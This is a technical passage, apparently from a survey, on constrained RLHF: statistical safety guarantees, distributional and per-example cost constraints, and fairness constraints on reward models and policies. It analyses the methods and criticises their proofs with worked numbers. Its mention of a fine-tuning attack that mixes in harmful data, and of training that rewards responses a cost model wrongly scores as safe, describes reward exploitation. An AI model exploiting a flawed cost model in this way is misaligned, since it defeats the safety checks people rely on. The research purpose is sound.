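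Suppose the limit is 0, the average test cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and $\delta = 0.1$. With 4,000 test responses, the upper bound is about −0.3 and the model passes. With 100 responses, the bound is about 0.8 and the model fails.

The 90% confidence applies to the procedure rather than to the responses: if developers repeated it many times with fresh data, at most 10% of the runs would return a model whose true average cost exceeded the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy that gave the complete answer slightly less than half the time could still pass. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model without Safe RLHF's safe and unsafe labels, so an average cost below 0 does not by itself mean the typical response is safe.

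In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, each using 1,000 resampled prompts, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. But because no model exceeded the limit, the trials don't show how well the test catches unsafe ones. In one run at each of five limits with Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

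### The whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of a model's costs with the reference model's. Its method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often. The even mixture of A and C raises average safety from 4.7 to 5, but it fails the dominance requirement because it also raises the share of complete answers from a third to a half.

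The constraint that RAD uses in training is weaker than dominance:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\}\, dq \ge \kappa$$

This measure adds up the reductions in cost and ignores the increases. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 0, while 90% of the new model's responses cost −12 and 10% cost 50. With equal weights ($w = 1$), the reductions add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies $\kappa = 10$ even though a tenth of the responses became far worse. Any policy that lowers the average cost by $\kappa$ also satisfies the equal-weight constraint, so in theory the constraint is looser than a limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not certify dominance. They say the increases typically approach zero by the end of training, but their proof does not establish this.

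The weights $w(q)$ make the method more useful by letting it focus on high-cost responses. Putting all the weight on the 10% of responses with the highest cost targets their average cost, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). If dominance holds, CVaR falls by at least $\kappa$. Other weightings increase the emphasis on high-cost responses more gradually.

Chittepu and colleagues used RAD to train Qwen2.5-3B for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared it mainly with Safe RLHF. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights, 96% with exponential weights and 97% with CVaR weights. The CVaR version reduced the worst costs, but it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and scored lower for helpfulness. The exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. RAD also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from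 Safe RLHF, but the equal-weight version used that algorithm too and did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains probably came from the weighting.

### The probability of a failure

A chance constraint limits how often failures occur. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use one to preserve a model's safety training while it learns a new task. They take 5,000 prompts with safe responses and measure how much less likely each response has become:

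$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training. The constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With their settings of $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the safe responses may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability. An average limit of 0.1 on $\Delta$ would be much looser. Nearly 10% of the examples could worsen by more than 1, even if none of the others improved.

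The count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so it has no useful gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never below the count, $\max\{1 + 10(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\}$. With $\tau = 0.1$ this simplifies to $10\max\{\Delta_i, 0\}$, and the constraint limits the average of $\max\{\Delta_i, 0\}$ to 0.005. This guarantees the 5% limit, because if more than 5% of the examples exceeded 0.1, they alone would push the average above 0.005.

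In the main experiments, the method imposes a strict average limit under which gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. None of the rival methods combined an ordinary average limit with the same algorithm, so the results don't show how much the new constraint contributed.

The algorithm filters each training step. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the new task and $g$ is the excess over the limit, the update direction is

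$$d = -\nabla \mathcal{L} - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right\}$$

The method leaves an ordinary step unchanged if it keeps the model within the limit. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction needed to keep the model there, with $\kappa$ setting how quickly the model may approach the limit. It recalculates its multiplier at every step, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier builds up from past violations. With exact gradients and very small steps, the model would always stay within the limit. In practice, the gradients are estimated from batches of 10 examples, so violations remain possible.

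Entesari and Fazlyab trained only rank-32 LoRA adapters on three models that had already had safety training. The tasks were SST-2 (judging the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (sorting news stories by topic) and GSM8K (school mathematics). To simulate an attack, they made half the training data harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In the table, harm is the percentage of the model's responses to 700 new harmful prompts that a classifier flagged, and accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on the task. "Before" refers to the model after safety training but before training on the new task.

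| Model and task | Harm: before | Ordinary | Constrained | Accuracy: before | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 34.0 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0 | 54.5 | 34.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6 | 67.2 | 53.6 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
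| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 77.6 | 83.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6 | 91.5 | 78.5 | 85.0 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The constraint kept harm within about 1 percentage point of its starting level, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. The constraint reduced accuracy slightly on the two classification tasks but by a large amount for Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics. On that task another method, SafeGrad, reached 54.2% accuracy with 49.5% harm, so the choice between the two methods depends on how much harm is acceptable.

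The constraint preserves the starting model's behaviour, whether good or bad. Initial safety training raised the share of harmful prompts that drew flagged responses from 55.3% in the original Llama model to 78.6%, and the constraint then held it near that level. A chance constraint also doesn't limit how bad the failures are. In Qwen3.5-9B, the share of flagged responses barely changed, but the 90th percentile of the harm scores rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86.

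Entesari and Fazlyab also solved the same constrained problem with a primal-dual method on Qwen3.5-4B. On SST-2, harm was 31.1% with the primal-dual method and 31.7% with the gradient filter. The corresponding figures were 34.6% and 32.4% on AG News, and 38.0% and 30.3% on GSM8K. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points between the two methods. The GSM8K result is weak evidence for the filter because neither method learned the task. Accuracy fell from 17.0% to 15.5% and 14.0%, respectively. Unlike the primal-dual method, the filter also doubles the time per training step.

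### Every training example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that a chance constraint allows arbitrarily large violations as long as they are rare. They instead set a limit on every training example and give each example its own multiplier, which rises while the example breaks the limit and falls once the example meets it. Under an average constraint, a single multiplier applies to all the examples, so training gives the constraint the same weight on easy examples as on difficult ones.

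Some examples may be mislabelled or have constraints that are impossible to satisfy, so a relaxed version replaces the limit $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon + u_i$ for each example $i$ and adds a penalty proportional to the average of $u_i^2$. Squaring $u_i$ penalizes large exceptions much more heavily than small ones.

Hounie and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter Llama model close to a helpful but unsafe version of itself. They required its probability of refusal to be high enough on every unsafe training prompt and low enough on every safe one. On test data, the worst 5% of violations averaged 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average constraint and 0.32 under a fixed penalty. The model also stayed closer to the helpful version, with a KL divergence of 0.19, compared with 0.38 and 1.9 respectively.

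Hounie and colleagues found that tightening an average limit left the largest violations in place on another task, ranking search results. Raising a fixed penalty also left them in place.

The model with a limit on every example refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average constraint lowered the win rate by 9%. AlpacaEval would not detect the needless refusals that XSTest measures. The constraint also counts only refusals as safe, so if annotators labelled the risky prompt unsafe, the constraint would push the model towards C and never towards the partial answer.

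A limit on every training example constrains the probability that the model refuses, so a model that meets the limit can still occasionally comply. Hounie and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to test prompts, but they left a mathematical bound for new prompts to future work.

### Unfamiliar prompts and mistaken cost models

None of these guarantees covers prompts unlike those used in training or testing. HC-RLHF's proof assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, but attackers choose prompts that produce harmful responses. Suppose attacks make up 1% of the test prompts and responses to them have a cost of 20, while all other responses have a cost of −5. The average cost is −4.75, below a limit of 0. If attacks later make up 30% of prompts, the average rises to 2.5, which is over the limit, although the model has not changed.

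Emphasising the worst responses may help somewhat. Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The version with exponential weights was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% of the prompts, more harmful on 20%, and tied on the rest. With equal weights, RAD was less harmful on 38% and more harmful on 40%. The differences are modest, and results varied considerably between training runs.

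A guarantee also depends on the quantity it limits. Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint protects the probability of fixed safe responses, which is only a proxy for the safety of what the model writes. When they started from a version of Qwen3.5-4B that another defence had made safer, constrained fine-tuning raised harm from 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. They conclude that the proxy misses part of what made the starting model safe, though they had not retuned their settings for that model.

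A learned cost model adds its own errors. Pandit and colleagues had human experts check two cost models' labels for Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's own cost model marked 94 responses as safe, of which the experts judged 8 unsafe. A newer one marked 786 as safe, of which the experts judged 72 unsafe. The experts also judged at least 628 responses safe that the older model had marked unsafe. One response called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and advised against it, but received an unsafe score, apparently because of its wording.

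False alarms like this mainly reduce usefulness, but missed harms undermine the guarantee. About 9% of the responses that each cost model passed were harmful, so at that error rate, a policy whose responses all passed would still give an unsafe one about once in 11 times. Training can make this worse, because it rewards responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Testing more responses with the same cost model would narrow HC-RLHF's statistical margin but would not correct these errors.

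## Fairness as a constraint, and fairness as care for the worst-off group

Unequal treatment shows up only in comparisons between groups, so a fairness constraint usually limits the difference between group averages. Other methods ignore this difference and try to improve the result for whichever group does worst.

### Group differences in reward models

Much of this work concerns the reward model, because its errors shape what the policy learns. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) treated eight academic disciplines, such as physics and economics, as social groups and tested whether reward models give the same average score to expert-written abstracts of scientific papers from each. Every reward model had statistically significant differences in average score between disciplines, and models that did better on standard benchmarks tended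 to be fairer. This is weak evidence about race or gender, and some of the differences may come from the writing conventions in each discipline.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested for stereotypes directly and found that leading reward models penalized racial and religious stereotypes but favored gender and occupational ones. These tendencies cancelled out in the overall scores. A model's benchmark rank did not predict its gender or occupational bias. The models that penalized stereotypes most strongly scored irrelevant responses higher than coherent stereotyped ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models represent the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to adopt a group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

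A stricter test keeps the response fixed and changes only the person described in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applied this test to Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 16 sampled responses per prompt. The model gave the same response systematically higher rewards when the prompt included "white" or "male".

That gap alone would not make a policy unfair. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so a bonus that every response to a prompt receives cancels out in the formula for the best policy. Differences in average score between disciplines cancel out too. A policy changes only if the reward model gives higher scores to different responses for different groups. The Skywork model also did this, giving extra reward to responses written for the version of the prompt it was scoring. Training on such rewards teaches a policy to tailor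 its answers to a person's group. Song (2025), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 and found that a reward model's bias can carry over into the policy.

An audit's design can affect its results as much as the bias it looks for. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a significant effect after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first helped candidates, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. They studied language models' decisions, not reward models, but single audits of reward models should be read with the same caution.

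### Three definitions of equal treatment

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, introduced FARO, a method that trains a reward model under a fairness constraint. Each preference pair carries a sensitive attribute $S$, such as gender, which should not affect the result, and an unrestricted attribute $U$, such as age, which may. The attributes can describe the user or the people mentioned in the prompt. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, let

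$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

be the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice people made.

**Demographic parity** usually means that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. A bank would satisfy it by approving the same share of loan applications from men and women. FARO applies it to the average of $p$:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{dp}} = \max_{i,j}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j]\,\big| \le \gamma$$

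A high $p$ always means a correct prediction, because $y_w$ is by definition the preferred response. FARO's version therefore requires the reward model to predict preferences about equally well for every group. This requirement doesn't depend on what those preferences are, so if annotators in every group rewarded the same stereotype, a reward model that learned it equally well from all of them would satisfy it.

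**Equalised odds** usually concerns errors. Among people who would repay a loan, each group should have the same chance of approval, and the same should hold among people who would not. FARO's version is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{eo}} = \max_{i,j,y}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i, Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j, Y=y]\,\big| \le \kappa$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the reward model ranks the pair correctly and 0 if it does not. In the loan example, the condition is a fact about the applicant. Here it is the reward model's own success, so the constraint equalises confidence and leaves error rates free. Suppose a reward model's average $p$ is 0.8 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, for both groups. It satisfies this constraint exactly, even if it is right on 90% of one group's pairs and 50% of the other's. Demographic parity would detect the problem, because the overall averages are 0.76 and 0.60.

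**Conditional parity** compares groups within each value of $U$, for example women and men of the same age:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cf}} = \max_{i,j,k}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i, U=k] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j, U=k]\,\big| \le \mu$$

Choi and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, but FARO compares different people who share one recorded attribute and may differ in others. A counterfactual test would change one person's group and keep everything else the same, as the test of the Skywork model did.

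*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "fairness" more broadly, to mean freedom from every kind of reward bias. This definition does not require parity between groups.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Suppose the average $p$ is 0.80 for one group and 0.70 for another, and the limit on the gap is 0.05. Training could satisfy this constraint by raising the second group to 0.80, but it could also do so by lowering the first group to 0.70. Making one group worse off without helping another is called levelling down.

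FARO also minimises the ordinary reward-model loss, which discourages levelling down. If every pair in a group had the same $p$, lowering the first group's $p$ from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the loss on its pairs from 0.22 to 0.36. But the loss is averaged over all pairs, so if the first group supplied a tenth of the data, the overall loss would rise by only about 0.013. Lowering that group's $p$ might then meet the limit with the smallest increase in loss.

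Sometimes exact parity requires levelling down. Suppose that for every pair, 90% of the first group and 80% of the second prefer one response, and the reward model predicts these shares exactly. Its average $p$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ for the first group and $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ for the second. Since the predictions are correct, the gap comes from greater disagreement within the second group. Even assigning probability 1 to the more popular response would raise the second group's average only to 0.80, so parity would require the reward model to predict the first group's preferences less well than it can.

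*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism, which judges justice by equality alone, as its default, and that enforcing group fairness on this basis needlessly harms everyone involved. Moral philosophers have a related objection to strict egalitarianism, which is that it implies a world where everyone is equally badly off is better than one where people are better off by different amounts. The philosopher Campbell Brown has replied that supporters of the objection must explain what it means for one outcome to be better than another in some respect. The objection is hard to answer in the reward-model case, because worse predictions for the first group do not help the second.

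### How FARO trains the reward model

FARO adds the fairness violations to the loss, each with its own multiplier:

$$\min_\phi\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}}(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $C$ lists the amounts by which the group gaps exceed their limits. Choi and colleagues made two changes so that this would be practical to train.

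The usual fairness measures count correct decisions. A small change in the parameters usually leaves a count unchanged, so counts give no useful gradient for training. FARO instead uses the average of $p$, which is differentiable. Choi and colleagues say that this substitute is an upper bound on the true violation, but that is false if the true violation is a gap in correct rankings. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 on all of one group's pairs, while for the other group it is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.3 on the rest. Both averages are 0.6, so the measured gap is zero, yet the reward model correctly ranks all of the first group's pairs and only half of the second's.

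FARO also compares each group with one anchor group instead of comparing every pair. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine combined groups, which would need 36 pairwise comparisons but need only 8 with an anchor. The guarantee is looser, because two groups that are each within 0.05 of the anchor can still differ from each other by 0.10.

Training then alternates between the reward model and the multipliers, as in Safe RLHF. In each round, the reward model starts from random parameters and trains with fixed multipliers until the loss nearly stops changing. Each multiplier then rises, up to a maximum of $R$, if the reward model breaks the corresponding limit, and falls if it does not. After $T$ rounds, FARO returns the average of the parameters from all rounds.

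Choi and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this average violates the fairness limits by at most the sum of three terms. The first is the error left by stopping each round early. The second is proportional to $R/\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so more rounds reduce it. The third is an unspecified constant times $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the smallest group. With 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.17 before multiplying by the constant. For a small group, the uncertainty can therefore be larger than the gap a developer wants to remove.

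The proof assumes convexity, which ensures that the violation at the averaged parameters is no greater than the average violation across rounds. Neural networks do not have this property, so two networks trained from different random starting parameters can each be fair and accurate while the network with their averaged parameters is neither. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the reward models in the experiments.

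### Whether fairness carries over to the policy

Choi and colleagues also state a theorem comparing two policies that start from the same reference model and train with the same $\beta$. The policy trained on the FARO reward should be at least as fair as the one trained on an ordinary reward, up to a small slack. In the proof, they note that larger differences in reward produce larger differences in the policy's probabilities, and conclude that a smaller fairness violation in the reward model must produce a smaller violation in the policy.

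This step does not follow. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and each prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. For the reward model whose average $p$ is 0.6 for both groups, the best policy gives the preferred response 98% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. A reward model with $p = 0.80$ on every pair in one group and 0.70 on every pair in the other has a gap of 0.10, but its best policy gives the preferred response over 99.9% of the time in both groups. Here the reward model that violates parity produces the fairer policy. FARO may still help in practice, but the proof does not show that it does.

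A second result limits how much worse fairness can become during fine-tuning:

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \le \Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The bound is the same for a fair and an unfair reward, so it gives no reason to prefer FARO. It also becomes uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.5, where it allows the gap to grow by 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

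Choi and colleagues also prove that varying the fairness limits and $\beta$ traces a Pareto front between error and unfairness. They argue that some outcomes must be undominated because the settings lie in closed, bounded ranges and the outcome changes continuously with them. But any finite set of trained models also contains undominated ones, so the existence of a front is a weak result and doesn't show that the front is close to the best achievable one. The continuity claim is also doubtful, since two very different policies can be equally good at the same setting.

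### What the FARO experiments measured

Choi and colleagues built three reward models by adding a scoring layer to each of three small language models and training on PRISM, a preference dataset that groups its pairs by sociodemographic attributes. For BBQ, they took the answer that the reward model scored highest. For toxicity, a language model wrote ten responses to each prompt from HolisticBias, a dataset built around identity descriptions. The researchers used the reward model to choose one of the ten, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. The ratio in the table divides that rating by the rating without reranking, so lower is better. The other columns are on a percentage scale.

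| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous | Toxicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 63.91 | 83.20 | 14.73 | 0.712 |
| with demographic parity | 63.20 | 83.93 | 6.81 | 0.462 |
| with equalised odds | 63.72 | 82.71 | 12.96 | 0.193 |
| with conditional parity | 62.86 | 83.10 | 10.55 | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 42.14 | 71.92 | 11.91 | 1.007 |
| with demographic parity | 46.55 | 71.99 | 9.15 | 0.947 |
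| with equalised odds | 44.01 | 70.05 | 10.86 | 0.925 |
| with conditional parity | 45.92 | 71.73 | 9.01 | 0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 58.97 | 74.14 | 11.44 | 0.945 |
| with demographic parity | 59.18 | 75.11 | 9.11 | 0.906 |
| with equalised odds | 57.66 | 74.06 | 10.87 | 0.911 |
| with conditional parity | 58.91 | 73.12 | 8.04 | 0.935 |

Bias on ambiguous questions fell in all nine comparisons, with little loss of accuracy. The largest fall was Gemma's under demographic parity, from 14.73 to 6.81. Gemma made errors about as often as before, but the share that followed the stereotype fell from about 70% to 59%, as calculated from the BBQ formula.

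Equalised odds reduced BBQ bias least in all three models, which fits a definition that leaves error rates free. Yet it gave Gemma by far the lowest toxicity ratio, so a developer would choose a different version of Gemma depending on whether they measured BBQ bias or toxicity. In Phi-3-Mini and Qwen, toxicity improved only slightly under every definition.

These results don't isolate the effect of the fairness constraint, because the BBQ comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on PRISM without it. The baselines are the original language models, with Gemma's figures taken from published results. The FARO versions add the constraint, but they were also trained on PRISM and choose answers by reward score.

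The main results also don't include a policy trained on the fair reward, because the reward model only scores or reranks answers. Choi and colleagues describe a DPO version of FARO, which computes $p$ from the policy's own log-ratios and adds the fairness penalty to the DPO loss, but report no benchmark results for it.

A test on US census data about employment gives clearer evidence that the constraints work. Under demographic parity, the gap fell from 0.037 for a baseline classifier to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. Each of the three versions had the smallest gap on the fairness definition it was trained for.

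### Protecting the group that does worst

A max-min rule judges a policy by its result for the worst-off group. In the earlier case, lowering the first group's result from 0.80 to 0.70 gains nothing under this rule, because the lowest result is still 0.70. Raising the second group's result to 0.75 is an improvement, even if the gap between the groups widens.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min rule to RLHF because a single reward model learns an average of everyone's preferences. Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to a group that picks a certain response 90% of the time, and the rest pick it 20% of the time. The fitted probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$, so training favours that response for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a group loses more, relative to a policy trained for it alone, when its preferences are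 more distinctive and its share of the data is smaller. They call this an impossibility result, but any single policy, including a max-min policy, will fall short of separate policies when groups have opposing preferences.

Their method trains one reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

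Datasets often don't record which group an annotator belongs to. The method can find groups by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeating. In each round of reinforcement learning, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and uses PPO to raise that reward.

In experiments with Tulu2-7B, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. They then had GPT-4 judge the trained policies against the original model on 50 prompts. The table shows the policies' win rates, averaged over three pairs of groups.

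| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, 1:1 data | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The max-min policy served both groups best. However, balancing the data accounted for more than half of the smaller group's improvement, and it needs no new algorithm if the developer knows who belongs to which group.

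Finding the worst-off group requires measuring the groups' rewards on a common scale. Rewards fitted to comparisons do not provide one because they have no natural zero: adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. MaxMin-RLHF compares average rewards from separately trained reward models, so which group it identifies as worst-off can depend on the arbitrary constant in each model.

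Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing DPO losses, which depend only on differences between responses. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{D}_g) = \min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$ and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of that name. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times its loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the policy on the weighted loss. If two groups started with equal weights and kept losses of 0.5 and 0.9, a constant of 0.1 would bring the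 weights to about 0.12 and 0.88 after 50 updates of each.

The prompt also includes the user's group, so the policy can answer different groups differently. This removes much of the conflict that arises in MaxMin-RLHF, where all groups share a single set of answers. But it requires knowing the user's group, and a policy that answers according to group can stereotype its users.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. For the worst-off country, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary one. It also had smaller differences between countries. In simulations, weighting groups by the inverse of their size helped when only their sizes differed, but could not help when equal-sized groups differed in how hard their preferences were to learn. The robust version's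 adaptive weights handled both cases. The survey experiment used each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so it protected national majorities but ignored minorities within each country.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of who is worst off. In the earlier example, where 90% of people agree in one group and 80% in the other, the lowest possible DPO losses are 0.33 and 0.50, so the second group would keep gaining weight even after the policy had learned its preferences perfectly. A max-min rule would also give up a large benefit to one group for a tiny gain to the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they propose a setting that mixes the worst-case and average objectives. They also report that the rule has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

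*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies a related weakness in Group Relative Policy Optimization, the other GRPO. The method normalises rewards in a way that works poorly when users' rewards have different distributions. The paper proposes a modified version that treats diverse preferences more equitably.

### A minimum for one protected group

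A welfare floor asks for less than a max-min rule. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise the reward $r_1$ of a target population while guaranteeing a protected group an average reward of at least $J_{\min}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] \ge J_{\min}$$

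where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. This has the same form as a safety constraint, with the protected group's reward $r_2$ in place of the safety score. The best policy for each multiplier $\lambda$ also has the same form as before, so the algorithm only has to find $\lambda$. It starts at zero, stops there if the policy already meets the floor, and otherwise adjusts $\lambda$ in proportion to the shortfall. Lowering the target population's reward does not help to meet the floor, so the constraint gives no incentive to level down. Once the protected group reaches the floor, the constraint asks for nothing more.

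The rewards are estimates, so a policy that appears to meet the floor may fall below it. Latham and Moharrami give a cautious version that raises the floor by the largest likely estimation error. The policy it returns meets the true floor with high probability. If it finds no policy that clears the raised floor, it stops and reports this.

Like an average safety limit, the guarantee covers only an average over a fixed set of prompts, so some members of the protected group can still receive very bad answers. It also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the algorithm can compute exact averages, which is unrealistic for open-ended text. Because the rewards have no fixed zero point, an absolute floor is also arbitrary. Latham and Moharrami point out that a floor on the improvement over the reference policy avoids this problem, but it is a different requirement, since a badly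 served group could improve by the required amount and still be badly served.

Their experiment used about 74,000 pairs of responses with safety and helpfulness labels, and maximised safety subject to a floor on average helpfulness. The policy only chose between the two existing responses to each prompt, so no language model was fine-tuned. On the training data, average helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647, while the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The algorithm worked as intended on the estimated scores, but the experiment did not involve demographic groups, so whether a floor would protect a real social group remains untested.

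### Training directly against biased answers

Another approach rewards each response for being less biased, without comparing groups. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a policy this way in *BiasGRPO*. They had three commercial language models pick the most and least biased sentence in each of 9,000 sets of four, then trained a small reward model on the results. GRPO then sampled four responses to each prompt and scored them against one another, so the least biased response gets a positive training signal even if all four are biased.

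The policy was Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier preference training. On BOLD, a set of open-ended prompts about social groups, GRPO cut average toxicity from 0.029 to 0.014 and did better than DPO or PPO. On ambiguous BBQ questions, it raised accuracy from 27.5% to 31.2%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 30.0% for PPO. The gains over the original model, DPO and PPO were statistically significant, but 31.2% is below the 33% expected from random guessing. Sampling eight responses instead of four raised accuracy to 37.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA did not change significantly.

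The BBQ gain did not carry over to Llama 3.2 3B. GRPO again reduced toxicity, but accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, and it also fell slightly under DPO and PPO. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few BBQ-style questions. The reward model's training data also included BBQ sentences, so BBQ is not a fully independent test.

This objective can conflict with usefulness. For example, when told to fill a blank with "he/she", the trained Phi-2 policy wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues consider this desirable because the instruction forces a choice of gender, but a user might reasonably see it as a failure to follow instructions. They trained on the bias reward alone, so they did not test how to balance it against helpfulness. The reward also would not detect a policy that gave one group polite but less useful advice.

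### Why the definitions conflict, and who must choose

A developer cannot impose every fairness definition at once, and so has to choose between these ideas. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the best-known result about this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score for the chance of repaying a loan. Calibration requires that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. Balance requires that people who repay have the same average score $a$ in every group, and that people who default have the same average score $b$ in every group.

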